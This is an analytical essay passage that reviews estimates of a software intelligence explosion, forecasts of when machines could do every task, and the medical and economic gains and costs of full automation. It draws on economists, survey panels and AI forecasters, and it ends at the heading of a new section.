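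Tadepalli puts the returns to efficiency at 1.07, because efficiency has grown only slightly faster than the number of researchers, and the returns to capability at 3.45, based on METR's time horizon. If research work is split between short and long tasks in the same way as METR's test tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work people still do. Tadepalli drew each input at random from its plausible range 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since the ranges themselves are uncertain.

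The capability estimate looks too optimistic. It assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. But recognising that an idea deserves another try may take an expert only minutes, and agents with horizons of many hours still do it badly. If such decisions are essential, people may still be doing more of the research than the time horizon suggests.

The efficiency estimate pools four sources that disagree widely, so it could be wrong in either direction. If Tadepalli had used only the part of Gundlach and colleagues' result that doesn't depend on scale, the returns would be about 0.1, and the loop would be far from sustaining itself. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments. The 49 percent is therefore best read as a sign that the known data can't decide the question, even leaving aside the dispute over chips.

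Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, reach a similar position. They find that the evidence fits a "coherent pathway" to an explosion, but accept that productivity gains are not yet large enough to cause one. This is a good reason to prepare for an explosion, but not to expect one by a particular date.

### Measurements that would settle the dispute

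AI companies already have much of the missing information:

- **The cost of running AI at a fixed level of ability.** In Tadepalli's model, knowing how fast software alone lowers this cost would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about an explosion. Knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent.
- **Research budgets.** Companies could publish how much they spend on staff, on experiments and on running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last of these.
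- **The gain from each new model.** Companies could give some teams a new model and others its predecessor, then compare how much research they complete. METR's pilot with Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 did this for only one, easily scored task.
- **The size of useful experiments.** Companies could check how often a method that wins in small tests also wins in the largest models, and whether the tests have to grow over time.

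Measuring sigma itself requires an experiment, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill call for targeted ones in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. For example, a company could randomly give some teams more researchers and others more chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

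Doubling the number of researchers is probably too small a change to distinguish a sigma of 0.7 from a sigma of 1. If researchers and chips have equal cost shares, doubling would speed up research by 38 percent at a sigma of 0.7 and by 41 percent at a sigma of 1, and no manager could tell these apart. With ten times as many researchers, research would go 2.4 times as fast at a sigma of 0.7 and 3.2 times as fast at a sigma of 1. A company can't hire that many people for a test, but it could give a team ten times as many AI agents or cut the team's chips by nine tenths.

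Evidence that sigma is near 0.7 and that experiments have to grow with the models would largely confirm Erdil and Barnett's view. If small experiments were enough and efficiency were rising much faster than research effort, Eth and Davidson's explosion would be the more likely outcome once AI could do all of the research.

### From better software to automated hospitals

Even a successful loop produces only software. To improve itself, AI needs to be good at finding better algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow capability, while most economic output depends on broader ones. The loop could make AI superhuman at coding and mathematics but leave it poor at running a building site or calming a frightened patient, where feedback is slow and data are scarce. A very good automated researcher might find ways to learn from much less data, but somebody would still have to collect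 that data and test the result in real workplaces.

A shortage of AI workers would probably not be the main obstacle to automating tasks done at a computer. If OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, a tenfold gain in efficiency would raise this to 200 million, more than the number of people with jobs in the United States. Automating a laboratory would also require robots that can handle tissue samples, and automating a factory would require machines that can do its manual work. Better software could design these robots and control them well, but people or existing machines would have to build the first ones and the factories to make more.

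Physical equipment has grown more slowly than software. A forum post by an engineer, *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, notes that South Korea's stock of buildings and equipment grew by about 13 percent a year at its fastest. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes almost 19 years.

The engineer argues that AI could beat this record because much of the cost of complex equipment is the cost of skilled labour. An MRI scanner, for example, can cost over $1 million, largely because its magnet requires specialised machines that manufacturers make in small numbers. If skilled labour were free, such equipment could become much cheaper. Energy need not be a major constraint either, since within about a year a solar panel generates as much energy as was used to make it. But much of the skilled labour in this supply chain is manual, and AI can't make that part free until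 robots can do it. The argument is therefore much stronger for the second generation of robots than for the first.

Likewise, Erdil and Barnett expect that AI could speed up chip production only after companies throughout the semiconductor industry, and probably its suppliers, were using it. Each of those companies would have to buy the machines, rearrange its work and check that the results were reliable.

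Hospitals would take even longer to automate. A robot nurse would need its own trials, as a new drug does, and then a hospital willing to use it.

Suppose that automating a hospital would take 20 years, with 8 years for the software to become good enough and then 12 to build the machines, test them and get them approved. If automated AI research cut the first stage to one year, automating the hospital would still take 13 years. If better software also halved the second stage, it would take 7 years.

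## Putting a date on full automation

Estimates of when machines will be able to do every task range from about 2030 to the end of the next century. Some forecasters extend the historical trend, some simulate an economy in which automation speeds up further automation, and some ask experts. Each method can be wrong by decades, and two people who give the same date may define full automation differently.

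### Extending the trend since 1950

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 percent of the tasks in US private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. The automation rate, which is the percentage of not-yet-automated tasks that become automated in a year, averaged about 1.7 percent. If this rate, x, stays constant, the time it takes to shrink the remaining share of tasks from a to b is

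years = ln(a/b) / x

Shrinking the last 19 percent to 1 percent would therefore take 2.94/0.017, or 173 years.

| Automation rate | Years from 19 to 1 percent | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 percent (half the historical rate) | 346 | 2369 |
| 1.7 percent (the historical rate) | 173 | 2196 |
| 4.2 percent (the US computer industry, 1987 to 2017) | 70 | 2093 |
| 5.1 percent (three times the historical rate) | 58 | 2081 |
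| 17 percent (ten times the historical rate) | 17 | 2040 |

If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining work each year, they never finish. At 1.7 percent a year, reducing the remaining share from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would take another 135 years. The forecast date therefore depends partly on how small a remainder the forecaster counts as full automation.

The historical rate has been steady, averaging 1.6 percent between 1950 and 1975, 1.9 percent between 1975 and 2000, and 1.7 percent after that. Industrial robots, personal computers and the internet all spread in those years without changing it much, which is the best reason to expect AI won't change it much either. Bayesian Investor replies that AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when systems began to apply what they had learned on one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end in 2023 at the latest, so the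 data can't show whether this matters.

These shares are the "heroic measurement" that Jones and Tonetti got from ChatGPT. They asked it to list tasks that had been essential to an industry for decades and that people could in principle do. They then asked how much of each task machines did in various years, and averaged the answers. ChatGPT can probably date the switch from hand threshing to combine harvesters, but it has much less evidence for the share of factory management that was automated in 1957. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called this step the key "weak link" in their results. If the true rate were half as high, the wait would double to 346 years.

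Even an accurate count would be hard to interpret. The list includes only tasks that people already did in 1950, such as tilling the soil, and treats newer activities as new ways of doing old tasks. It also gives every task the same weight, although workers earned 58 percent of business income in 2023 by doing 19 percent of the tasks. Automating those remaining tasks is therefore a much bigger job than you would expect from their number.

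### Letting automation speed itself up

A constant rate leaves out the possibility that automation helps with the research that leads to more automation. Jones and Tonetti's simulation includes this feedback. In it, the economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, and new ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people. Companies automate a task as soon as a machine can do it more cheaply than a person, and the extra output pays for more research.

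Jones and Tonetti run the simulation in two ways. In one, AI continues the historical pattern, and machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth.

In the other case, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth passes 6 percent in 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. If every task is eventually automated, income becomes infinite around 2060. Slides that Charles Jones presented in May 2026 show a slightly faster version, in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040.

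Jones and Tonetti also test what happens if machines can never do about 3 percent of tasks. In the slow simulation, this makes no visible difference to growth for 75 years. People living through this century could not tell from growth statistics whether full automation was coming.

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a single number, Φ:

Φ ≈ (p + x/(1 − σ)) / g

Here p is how fast people get better at their tasks (0.5 percent a year), x is the initial automation rate, σ is the elasticity of substitution and g is the initial growth of total output (3 percent a year). Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and levels off if it is below 1. With a σ of 0.3, Φ is about 2 in the computer-industry case. In the historical case it is about 1. The full model gives 0.95, so growth levels off, though at 19 percent a year and only in the very distant future.

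A result this close to the threshold is sensitive to the inputs. In January, Jones and Tonetti used a σ of 0.5 and got a Φ of 1.40 for the historical case, from which they calculated that income would become infinite after 178 years. In the March version of the same case, income never becomes infinite. If the automation rate is half what ChatGPT reported, the formula gives a Φ of about 0.57, and growth would settle at little more than 1 percent a year. The simulation can't determine what happens in the long run if AI merely continues the past, but in all these versions the outcome would take a very long time to arrive.

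The computer-industry case begins in about 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent a year, but US output per hour has recently grown only about half as fast, so the predicted start has not happened. It is safer to read the case as predicting an explosion about 40 years after machines in every industry start improving as fast as computers have. If that happened in 2030, the explosion would come around 2070.

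Jones and Tonetti regard their two cases as extremes, but other forecasters expect faster growth than either. In Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, director Jaime Sevilla and head of data Yafah Edelman discuss a forecast of 10 percent growth a year by 2035 and expect forecasting to break down by about 2040. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The history of the computer industry does not rule out such growth, because no industry has ever had machines that could learn most of its remaining tasks.

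### A network of research fields

Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas and a single process of automation, so machines can't take over research before they take over the rest of the economy. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek instead use an innovation network, in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let programmers run larger experiments.

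Links like these can cause an explosion that no field could sustain alone. Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in software leads, after diminishing returns, to a further improvement of 0.6 percent in software and 0.5 percent in chips, and that chips have the same effects in reverse. If software could improve only itself, the gains would shrink from 1 percent to 0.6 percent to 0.36 percent and fade away. If both fields improve by 1 percent and help each other, the next gain is 1.1 percent in each, then 1.21 percent, and progress accelerates. (These numbers are invented to show the mechanism.)

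In the network model, growth can therefore explode while bottlenecks remain, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's simulations it explodes only after machines have taken over practically all of the weak links. This difference affects the date of full automation. If an explosion starts in software and chips while people still do most manual work, far more research effort becomes available for robotics. If it can start only at the end, manual tasks have to be automated at roughly the ordinary pace.

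The network model gives a condition for an explosion, but turning that condition into a date requires a schedule for automating each field. The forecasters disagree about that schedule.

### What surveys of experts measure

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, got two incompatible answers in 2023. It asked some researchers when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the wording Karnofsky quoted, and their median date for an even chance was 2047. It asked others when all occupations would be fully automatable, and their median was 2116.

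The date by which machines can do every occupation is 69 years later than the date by which they can do every task. It should be no later, because a machine that can do every task can do every occupation.

The wording probably explains much of the gap. "Task" suggests something short and well defined, such as reading a scan, while "occupation" suggests a surgeon's whole job, which includes coordinating a team and dealing with the unexpected. Erdil's example of the travel agent rests on the same distinction. AI Impacts also had respondents consider particular jobs and name one they expected to be among the last to be automated before they gave a date for all occupations. Thinking about such a difficult case first may well have led them to give a later date.

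AI Impacts told both groups to consider what would be feasible and ignore adoption, but this instruction is easier to forget when picturing an occupation. Someone may say 2116 because they can't imagine patients accepting a robot surgeon before then.

The answers are also unstable over time. In AI Impacts's 2022 survey, the medians were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. In the 2023 survey, they were 2047 and 2116, which are 13 and 48 years earlier.

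A more recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), uses a tighter definition. In April and May 2026, its panel estimated when an AI system on the market would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system has to do so on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. This is a weaker version of the second finishing line, since a tenth of the computer work can remain and the machine can cost more than the worker.

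The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters have strong records in forecasting tournaments, and their median date was 2047.

The date of 2050 leaves out the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen this century. If that chance is included, the probability by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, and an even chance arrives in about 2057. (This combines medians from separate questions, so it is only approximate.)

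The panel's date for automating 90 percent of computer tasks is later than the 2047 that AI Impacts found for all tasks, including physical ones, even though the panel's goal is easier. The two surveys asked different people at different times, and evidently those differences and the wording affected the dates more than the difference in difficulty did.

### How well forecasters have done so far

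Forecasts for 2050 can't be checked yet, but the same people also make forecasts that can be checked sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the longest task that an AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, on METR's time-horizon scale. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

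Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes a similar miss in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January she predicted that the 50 percent time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would pass 40 hours. Within weeks, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous version. Cotra, who now works at METR, warns that the figure is very uncertain. By autumn, GPT-6 Astra had reportedly reached about a working week, near the top of her range.

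These forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve at software tasks, where its progress has been fastest. That is a good reason to bring forward the dates for automating AI research and other computer work, but a weaker reason to do so for jobs like plumbing.

In 2025, Erdil argued for multi-decade timelines, expecting automation later than people who forecast AI for a living but sooner than a broader panel of experts. He gave a 30 percent chance that remote work would be automated within ten years and a 50 percent chance within about twenty. Those estimates fit a constant chance of about 3.5 percent a year, or roughly 39 percent by 2039. A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave only about a 20 percent chance of reaching an easier goal by 2039.

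Agents still mismanage long projects, which was the main obstacle he described. But time horizons have grown faster than their earlier trend since he wrote, and AI now does much of the work in AI research. The evidence favours a date before 2045 for remote work, though not necessarily long before, because the skills still missing may be the hardest to train.

### Forecasts for AI research alone

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, and they apply to a much smaller goal. Its August 2026 update extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The AI Futures Project assumes that the uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals, so that an uplift of 1 means no help at all. The time until the Automated Coder, when a company would rather lose its human engineers than its AI, is then

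months = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

where u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at the milestone and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's estimates are 2, 20 and 5 months. That makes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and a date in spring 2028.

This result is very sensitive to today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. In April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at 4. With that figure and a doubling time of 3.5 months, the wait is nine months. Kokotajlo's lower limit for today's uplift is 1.04, based on an experiment by METR. With that figure and the original doubling time, the wait would be almost four years.

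The AI Futures Project also extrapolated time horizons and AI companies' revenue, and got similar dates. Kokotajlo regards the agreement as a reason for more confidence. But it is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because the same people guessed the threshold for each method and all three trends depend on the same recent models.

The AI Futures Project's dates have moved a lot in both directions. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, had AI take over AI research during 2027. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029, and in April the group moved it to mid 2028. In August, the group judged that progress was running at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed.

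Then, in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) returned to 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, where they expect a Superhuman AI Researcher that year if nobody deliberately slows down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers with no AI. This doesn't require AI to be able to do every research task, because a company could prefer a huge number of AI researchers even if they were still worse than people at some parts of the job.

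The change came from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone is speeding up progress about 1.7-fold, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. But METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup anywhere between 1.3 and 3, and at the low end the same arithmetic gives an AI contribution of only about 1.2. Such an uncertain estimate of one company's rate of progress is weak evidence for moving a forecast by a year or more.

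The forecasts are easier to compare when sorted by finishing line:

| Source | What the forecast dates | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over an all-human team | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Erdil, April 2025 | Everything people do remotely | About 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | 90 percent of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens this century |
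| Bayesian Investor, July 2026 | Every task that economic growth requires | About 2030 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every task, including physical ones | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 |

None of these is a forecast of adoption, which would come later.

### One estimate from start to finish

Combining the three methods gives one estimate of when machines will be able to do 99 percent of tasks, including physical ones. The estimate starts from the historical trend and uses the forecasts to date the automation of computer work. The remaining time depends on how much the automation of physical tasks speeds up after that.

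1. **Tasks still left.** The 19 percent that remained in 2023 shrinks to about 18 percent by the start of 2027 at the historical rate.
2. **Computer and physical tasks.** Splitting the remaining tasks in half, as Jones and Tonetti split pay between computer work and other work, leaves 9 percent of each kind.
3. **A date for computer work.** The middle value is 2040. This is earlier than Erdil and the panel of experts expected, because forecasters have recently been too slow about this kind of work. The early value is 2030, which allows a few years for AI to spread from AI research to other fields. The late value is 2057, the panel's date after including the chance that it doesn't happen this century.
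4. **Physical tasks until then.** Machines continue to take over 1.7 percent of the remaining physical tasks each year, which leaves 7.2 percent in 2040.
5. **Physical tasks afterwards.** With unlimited engineers to design and program robots, the automation rate rises to five times the historical rate, or 8.5 percent a year. Shrinking 7.2 percent to 1 percent then takes ln(7.2)/0.085, or 23 years.

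The result is 2063. Changing the two most uncertain inputs gives the following dates:

| Machines can do all computer work by | Physical tasks go 3 times as fast | 5 times as fast | 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2072 | 2055 | 2043 |
| 2040 | 2079 | 2063 | 2052 |
| 2057 | 2090 | 2077 | 2067 |

The range is therefore 2043 to 2090. Each input is a judgement and the true values could lie outside the table, so the range isn't a confidence interval.

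The middle date depends little on how many of the remaining tasks are physical. If two thirds were physical instead of half, it would move only from 2063 to 2067. ChatGPT's measurements matter more. If the true historical rate was half what it measured and physical tasks still sped up fivefold, the middle date would be about 2090. Stopping at 99 percent also matters, because at 8.5 percent a year it would take another 27 years to get from 1 percent of tasks remaining to 0.1 percent.

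The date depends most on how much physical automation speeds up once machines can do all computer work. If it doesn't speed up, the date is 2156, however soon computer work is automated. Even a threefold speed-up would slightly exceed the record of the computer industry, which automated its tasks at about two and a half times the general rate. A tenfold speed-up would far exceed the record of any industry that Jones and Tonetti measured.

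Charles Jones points to self-driving cars as a reason for caution. Driverless vehicles finished a desert race organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in 2005, and more than 20 years later people still do most of the driving. But engineers spent much of that time on software development, which better AI would speed up. Bayesian Investor thinks software is no longer the main obstacle to replacing manual workers and that the remaining work is mostly ordinary hardware engineering. If robots that can learn any manual job arrive around 2030, as Bayesian Investor expects, machines would not have to take over physical tasks a few percent at a time, and full automation could come in the early 2030s.

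## Adding up the gains from full automation

Supporters of full automation promise cures for most diseases, longer lives, cheaper goods, freedom from unwanted work and relief from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Most of these gains don't require full automation. Cures, for example, mainly require machines that can do a large part of medical research. Only ending unwanted work for everyone requires machines that can do every task, and those may come decades later.

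### Cures and longer lives

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes the most detailed case for the medical gains in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicts that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in the field, and he thinks sufficiently clever researchers could make hundreds more. For example, biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. Many discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them at the same time. Amodei limits his estimate to a speed-up of about tenfold because some experiments depend on the results of others.

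In those 5 to 10 years, he expects AI to help prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, prevent Alzheimer's and cure most mental illness. He also thinks it could reduce cancer cases and deaths by at least 95 percent and double the human lifespan to 150 years. He admits he has no rigorous method for this list.

The cancer figure is higher than his own argument supports. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year for decades. At that pace, they would fall by 64 percent in 50 years and 87 percent in 100, so a 95 percent cut would take more than a century. The lifespan figure has even weaker support. Life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, but mostly because fewer children died of disease. Doubling it again would require slowing ageing. Some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent, which is encouraging but well short of double.

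Amodei expects clinical trials to speed up as well, because much of their time is spent measuring the effects of drugs that barely work. The COVID-19 vaccines were approved in nine months. But researchers can count infections within months in a vaccine trial, while in the Phase III trial of rentosertib they have to follow each patient for a year. A trial of an anti-ageing drug might take decades unless researchers find an early sign of ageing that regulators trust, which Amodei thinks may be the most important thing missing.

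None of this requires machines that can drive lorries or look after children. The AI Amodei describes does nearly everything a biologist does, but it can have people carry out its experiments. In Benjamin Jones's model of a laboratory, a tenfold speed-up requires machines to take over about half of the human tasks, on the generous assumption that equipment becomes infinitely productive. Existing factories and clinics could then make and deliver many of the drugs. Amodei guesses that about half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years.

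### Cheaper goods, less work and more ideas

Cheaper goods may need much more automation than cures do. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, call a tenfold increase in output a very conservative estimate, because a workforce of robots and digital workers could grow into the trillions. The weak-link formula gives the share of today's costs that machines would have to take over, and do without limit, to raise output tenfold while the displaced workers do nothing:

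| Sigma | Share of costs that machines must take over |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99.5 percent |
| 0.5 | 90 percent |
| 0.75 | 54 percent |

Most of the evidence supports low values of sigma, and at those values a tenfold gain requires nearly full automation. Individual goods can become cheap much sooner. Food, for example, became cheap while people still did most other work.

Poor countries could also grow quickly without full automation. Amodei's "dream scenario" for them is growth of 20 percent a year, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from new technology. At that rate, income per person in sub-Saharan Africa would rise from about $2,000 to about $5,000 in five years and $12,400 in ten. Amodei is less confident about such growth than about progress in biology, partly because AI can't easily remove corruption or weak institutions.

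Barnett and colleagues illustrate the gain in freedom from unwanted work by comparing adults today with children in traditional farming societies. Those children started helping on the farm as young as five because their families couldn't afford to let them play. As machines made families richer, parents sent their children to school, and most countries eventually outlawed child labour. Barnett and colleagues expect future laws to treat adult labour as "superfluous or even inhumane".

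Automating a large part of the economy is enough to free some people from work, since children stopped working long before machines could do every task. Freeing everyone is harder. If machines did 95 percent of today's paid work, people could in principle share the rest and each work about two hours a week, but few people can rewire a building or calm a patient with dementia, and those who can would still face pressure to do it. Full automation would remove that pressure. It would also end paid work that people enjoy, because firms choose which tasks to automate based on cost, not on how much workers dislike them.

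Research automation can keep offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas only if it keeps expanding. Suppose, for illustration, that the research effort needed for each further advance doubles every 20 years. A workforce of fixed size would then make progress half as fast after 20 years. If AI multiplied the effective workforce by ten and then stopped growing, progress would become ten times as fast but slow to today's pace after about 66 years. Automated researchers could put off that decline for as long as companies kept adding chips or improving the software, whereas the number of human researchers can't outgrow the population forever.

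### How much comes from research

Amodei expects much of the benefit of AI to come through research, and the heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI also emphasise science. In their essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett argue that ordinary work matters more. They divide up the growth of US output per hour, which averaged about 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022:

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
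|---|---|
| Research that private firms pay for | 0.2 |
| Public research | 0.2 |
| Better management, learning on the job and other productivity gains | 0.4 |
| More capital per worker, and a small remainder | 1.1 |

By this count, all research explains only about a fifth of the growth. Erdil and Barnett also estimate that 10 percent more labour would raise US output by about 6 percent, while 10 percent more research would raise it by a little over 1 percent. Even if research caused all growth in total factor productivity, the gain from 10 percent more research would be only about 3 percent.

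The market for automating ordinary work is also large. Mechanize's launch statement, which Zvi quotes in *You Better Mechanize*, puts wages at around $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. These sums measure what employers might save, but part of that saving is a loss to workers. Society as a whole gains only if the machines produce more than the workers did, or if the workers' free time is worth something.

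Estimates of the social returns to research, which count the benefits to everyone and not only to the inventor, are much larger. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) credits research with nearly all long-run growth in income per person. Firms keep adding capital largely because new inventions make it worth buying. Without new ideas, each extra machine of the same kind would add less to output than the last, and growth would eventually stop.

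To calculate the return, Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers imagine that the United States does no research for one year and then carries on as before. It saves what it would have spent, but reaches every later level of income a year late. The return on each dollar of research is

(g/r) / (x/y)

where g is the yearly growth in income per person (1.8 percent), r is the discount rate (5 percent) and x/y is the share of national income that goes to research (2.7 percent). Being 1.8 percent poorer in every future year costs as much as losing 36 percent of one year's income now. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives a benefit of $13.30 for each dollar.

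This figure assumes that research pays off immediately and causes all growth. If the benefits take an average of 6.5 years to arrive, the return falls to $9.60, and if they take 20 years, it falls to $4.90. Including the cost of all the extra capital needed to put inventions to use lowers the original figure to $4. Accounting for productivity gains that workers find on the job would lower it further. Including benefits to other countries and the full value of better health, much of which the calculation leaves out, would raise it. The US think tank ITIF (2020) reports an overall range of $4 to $20.

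High returns to research are consistent with Erdil and Barnett's figures. If research adds only 0.4 percentage points to growth instead of 1.8, the same formula still gives a return of about $3 for each dollar spent. Research can be an excellent investment and still account for little of a country's growth, because countries spend so little on it. But these are average returns, and AI would add an enormous amount of research at once, so the last projects added could be worth much less than the average.

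The answer also depends on how far ahead one looks. If AI doubled the supply of labour throughout the economy, output would rise once, by about 52 percent. If AI instead made research ten times as fast, annual growth would rise by 3.6 percentage points on Erdil and Barnett's figures, and the accumulated gain would match that 52 percent after about 12 years. If research causes all 1.8 points of annual growth, this would take about three years. Both estimates overstate the gain from faster research because they ignore that new ideas become harder to find.

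Full automation strengthens Erdil and Barnett's case. Today, each extra machine adds less output than the last because there are only so many people to operate machines. If machines could do every task, including building and running other machines, output could keep growing without new ideas until energy, land or materials ran short. Jones and Summers's calculation describes an economy where labour is scarce, so it probably overstates how much growth would depend on research after full automation.

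But research probably matters more for health than for income. An economy that only made more of the same goods would never cure Alzheimer's. A cure may add little to output per hour, especially if most of the patients have retired, yet be worth more to them than any increase in income. So Barnett can argue without contradiction that research contributes little to growth and, with his Mechanize co-founders, that medical cures are a main reason to automate everything.

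### The cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) counts these deaths among the harms of waiting for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He assumes it would lead to medicine that keeps everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. The average person alive today could then expect to live about 1,400 more years instead of 40. Some 6 million people would still die each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes, so a year's delay would mean about 56 million additional deaths.

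In their October 2025 essay, Barnett and colleagues make a similar argument for automating all jobs as soon as possible. They consider full automation inevitable, but think that achieving it sooner could extend the lives of billions of people who would otherwise die too soon to benefit.

Waiting would also reduce total output. Suppose full automation makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year until it is ten times as large, which takes about 24 years. The total loss from starting a year later would be nine times today's annual output, because the economy would reach each new level a year late. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the loss would be about four times today's annual output. Both figures depend on the economy achieving the tenfold gain.

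The count of lives depends on who is included. Bostrom deliberately considers only people who already exist. His earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* also includes the vast number of people who could live if civilisation spread through space. Delay then loses far more lives, but he concluded that safety still matters more than speed, because extinction would lose all of those future lives and delay only some of them.

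In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom criticises the 2026 paper for leaving out future generations. He also objects that it adds up people's well-being without accounting for what they want, and that it never mentions consent. Many people would refuse a gamble on living for a thousand years if losing meant their children would die. Haggstrom thinks AI companies should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. His objection applies less to full automation without superintelligence, which might involve a much smaller gamble.

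Discounting has a surprisingly large effect. If a person has the same chance m of dying each year, and future years count for less at a rate d, the value of the remaining life is

1/(m + d)

Without discounting, 1,400 years of life are worth 35 times as much as 40 years. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 years and the 40 years about 18, so the longer life is worth less than twice as much. Bostrom finds that a 3 percent rate makes it worth waiting longer for AI to become safer if life after superintelligence is longer but no better.

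The cures are not certain either. If they had only a 50 percent chance of working, a year's delay would lead to half as many deaths on average. Bostrom also considers a case in which medicine adds only 20 years to the average life instead of 1,360. Other medical advances could reduce the number of people who die while waiting.

Above all, the deaths would result from delaying medical research. Automating shops and offices more slowly would cause few deaths if research went ahead at full speed. Barnett and colleagues can use the cures as a reason to automate every job quickly only if fast medical progress depends on automating the rest of the economy. Erdil and Barnett make that claim about science in general. If they are wrong and the main obstacle is a shortage of good ideas, as Amodei believes, most of the lives could be saved without full automation.

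### Whether greater wealth would make people better off

Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (June 2025), based on a New York Times article, reports that Barnett was asked whether automating all labour is ethical. He replied that if society became much wealthier, this "just outweighs the downsides of people losing their jobs". Tech Newsday notes that Mechanize had offered no detailed plan for dealing with the lost jobs, though it mentioned a universal basic income.

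Barnett could be right about the total in dollars, but that total overstates the gain in welfare. Economists often assume that each doubling of income improves a person's life by about the same amount. A tenfold rise is about 3.3 doublings, so going from $20,000 to $200,000 a year would help a person about as much as going from $2,000 to $20,000. Under the same assumption, the total gain in welfare depends heavily on who receives the money.

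A job can also be worth more to a person than its wage. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the October essay promises medical cures but avoids explaining what role people would have in a fully automated economy. The essay devotes only two paragraphs to why full automation is desirable, and neither mentions what people would do all day.

*Life after work*, published two weeks later, gives part of an answer. Barnett and colleagues expect people to spend their time learning, playing games, socialising and travelling. Their comparison with child labour supports this less well than it first seems. Children who stopped working went to school, which prepared them for jobs, and their parents continued to earn a living for them. Adults who stopped working because of full automation would have no jobs to prepare for and nobody earning a living for them.

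Amodei discusses meaning more directly, arguing that most people are not the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. He enjoys swimming and video games although other people are far better at them, and he thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships. This is a good answer for people who worry about losing a sense of achievement, but it is less convincing for a nurse who values being needed, because patients who prefer a machine no longer need the nurse. Amodei admits he has few clear answers and finds it harder to say how people would make a living than how they would find meaning.

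Barnett and colleagues also point to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce. Citizens can retire at 50, and the minimum pension is over $5,700 a month. This shows that a small group can live very well on other people's work. But Barnett and colleagues give no evidence on whether Qataris are more satisfied with their lives than people who work longer, and citizens still hold the other 6 percent of jobs.

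## Who would have income and power if labour were not needed

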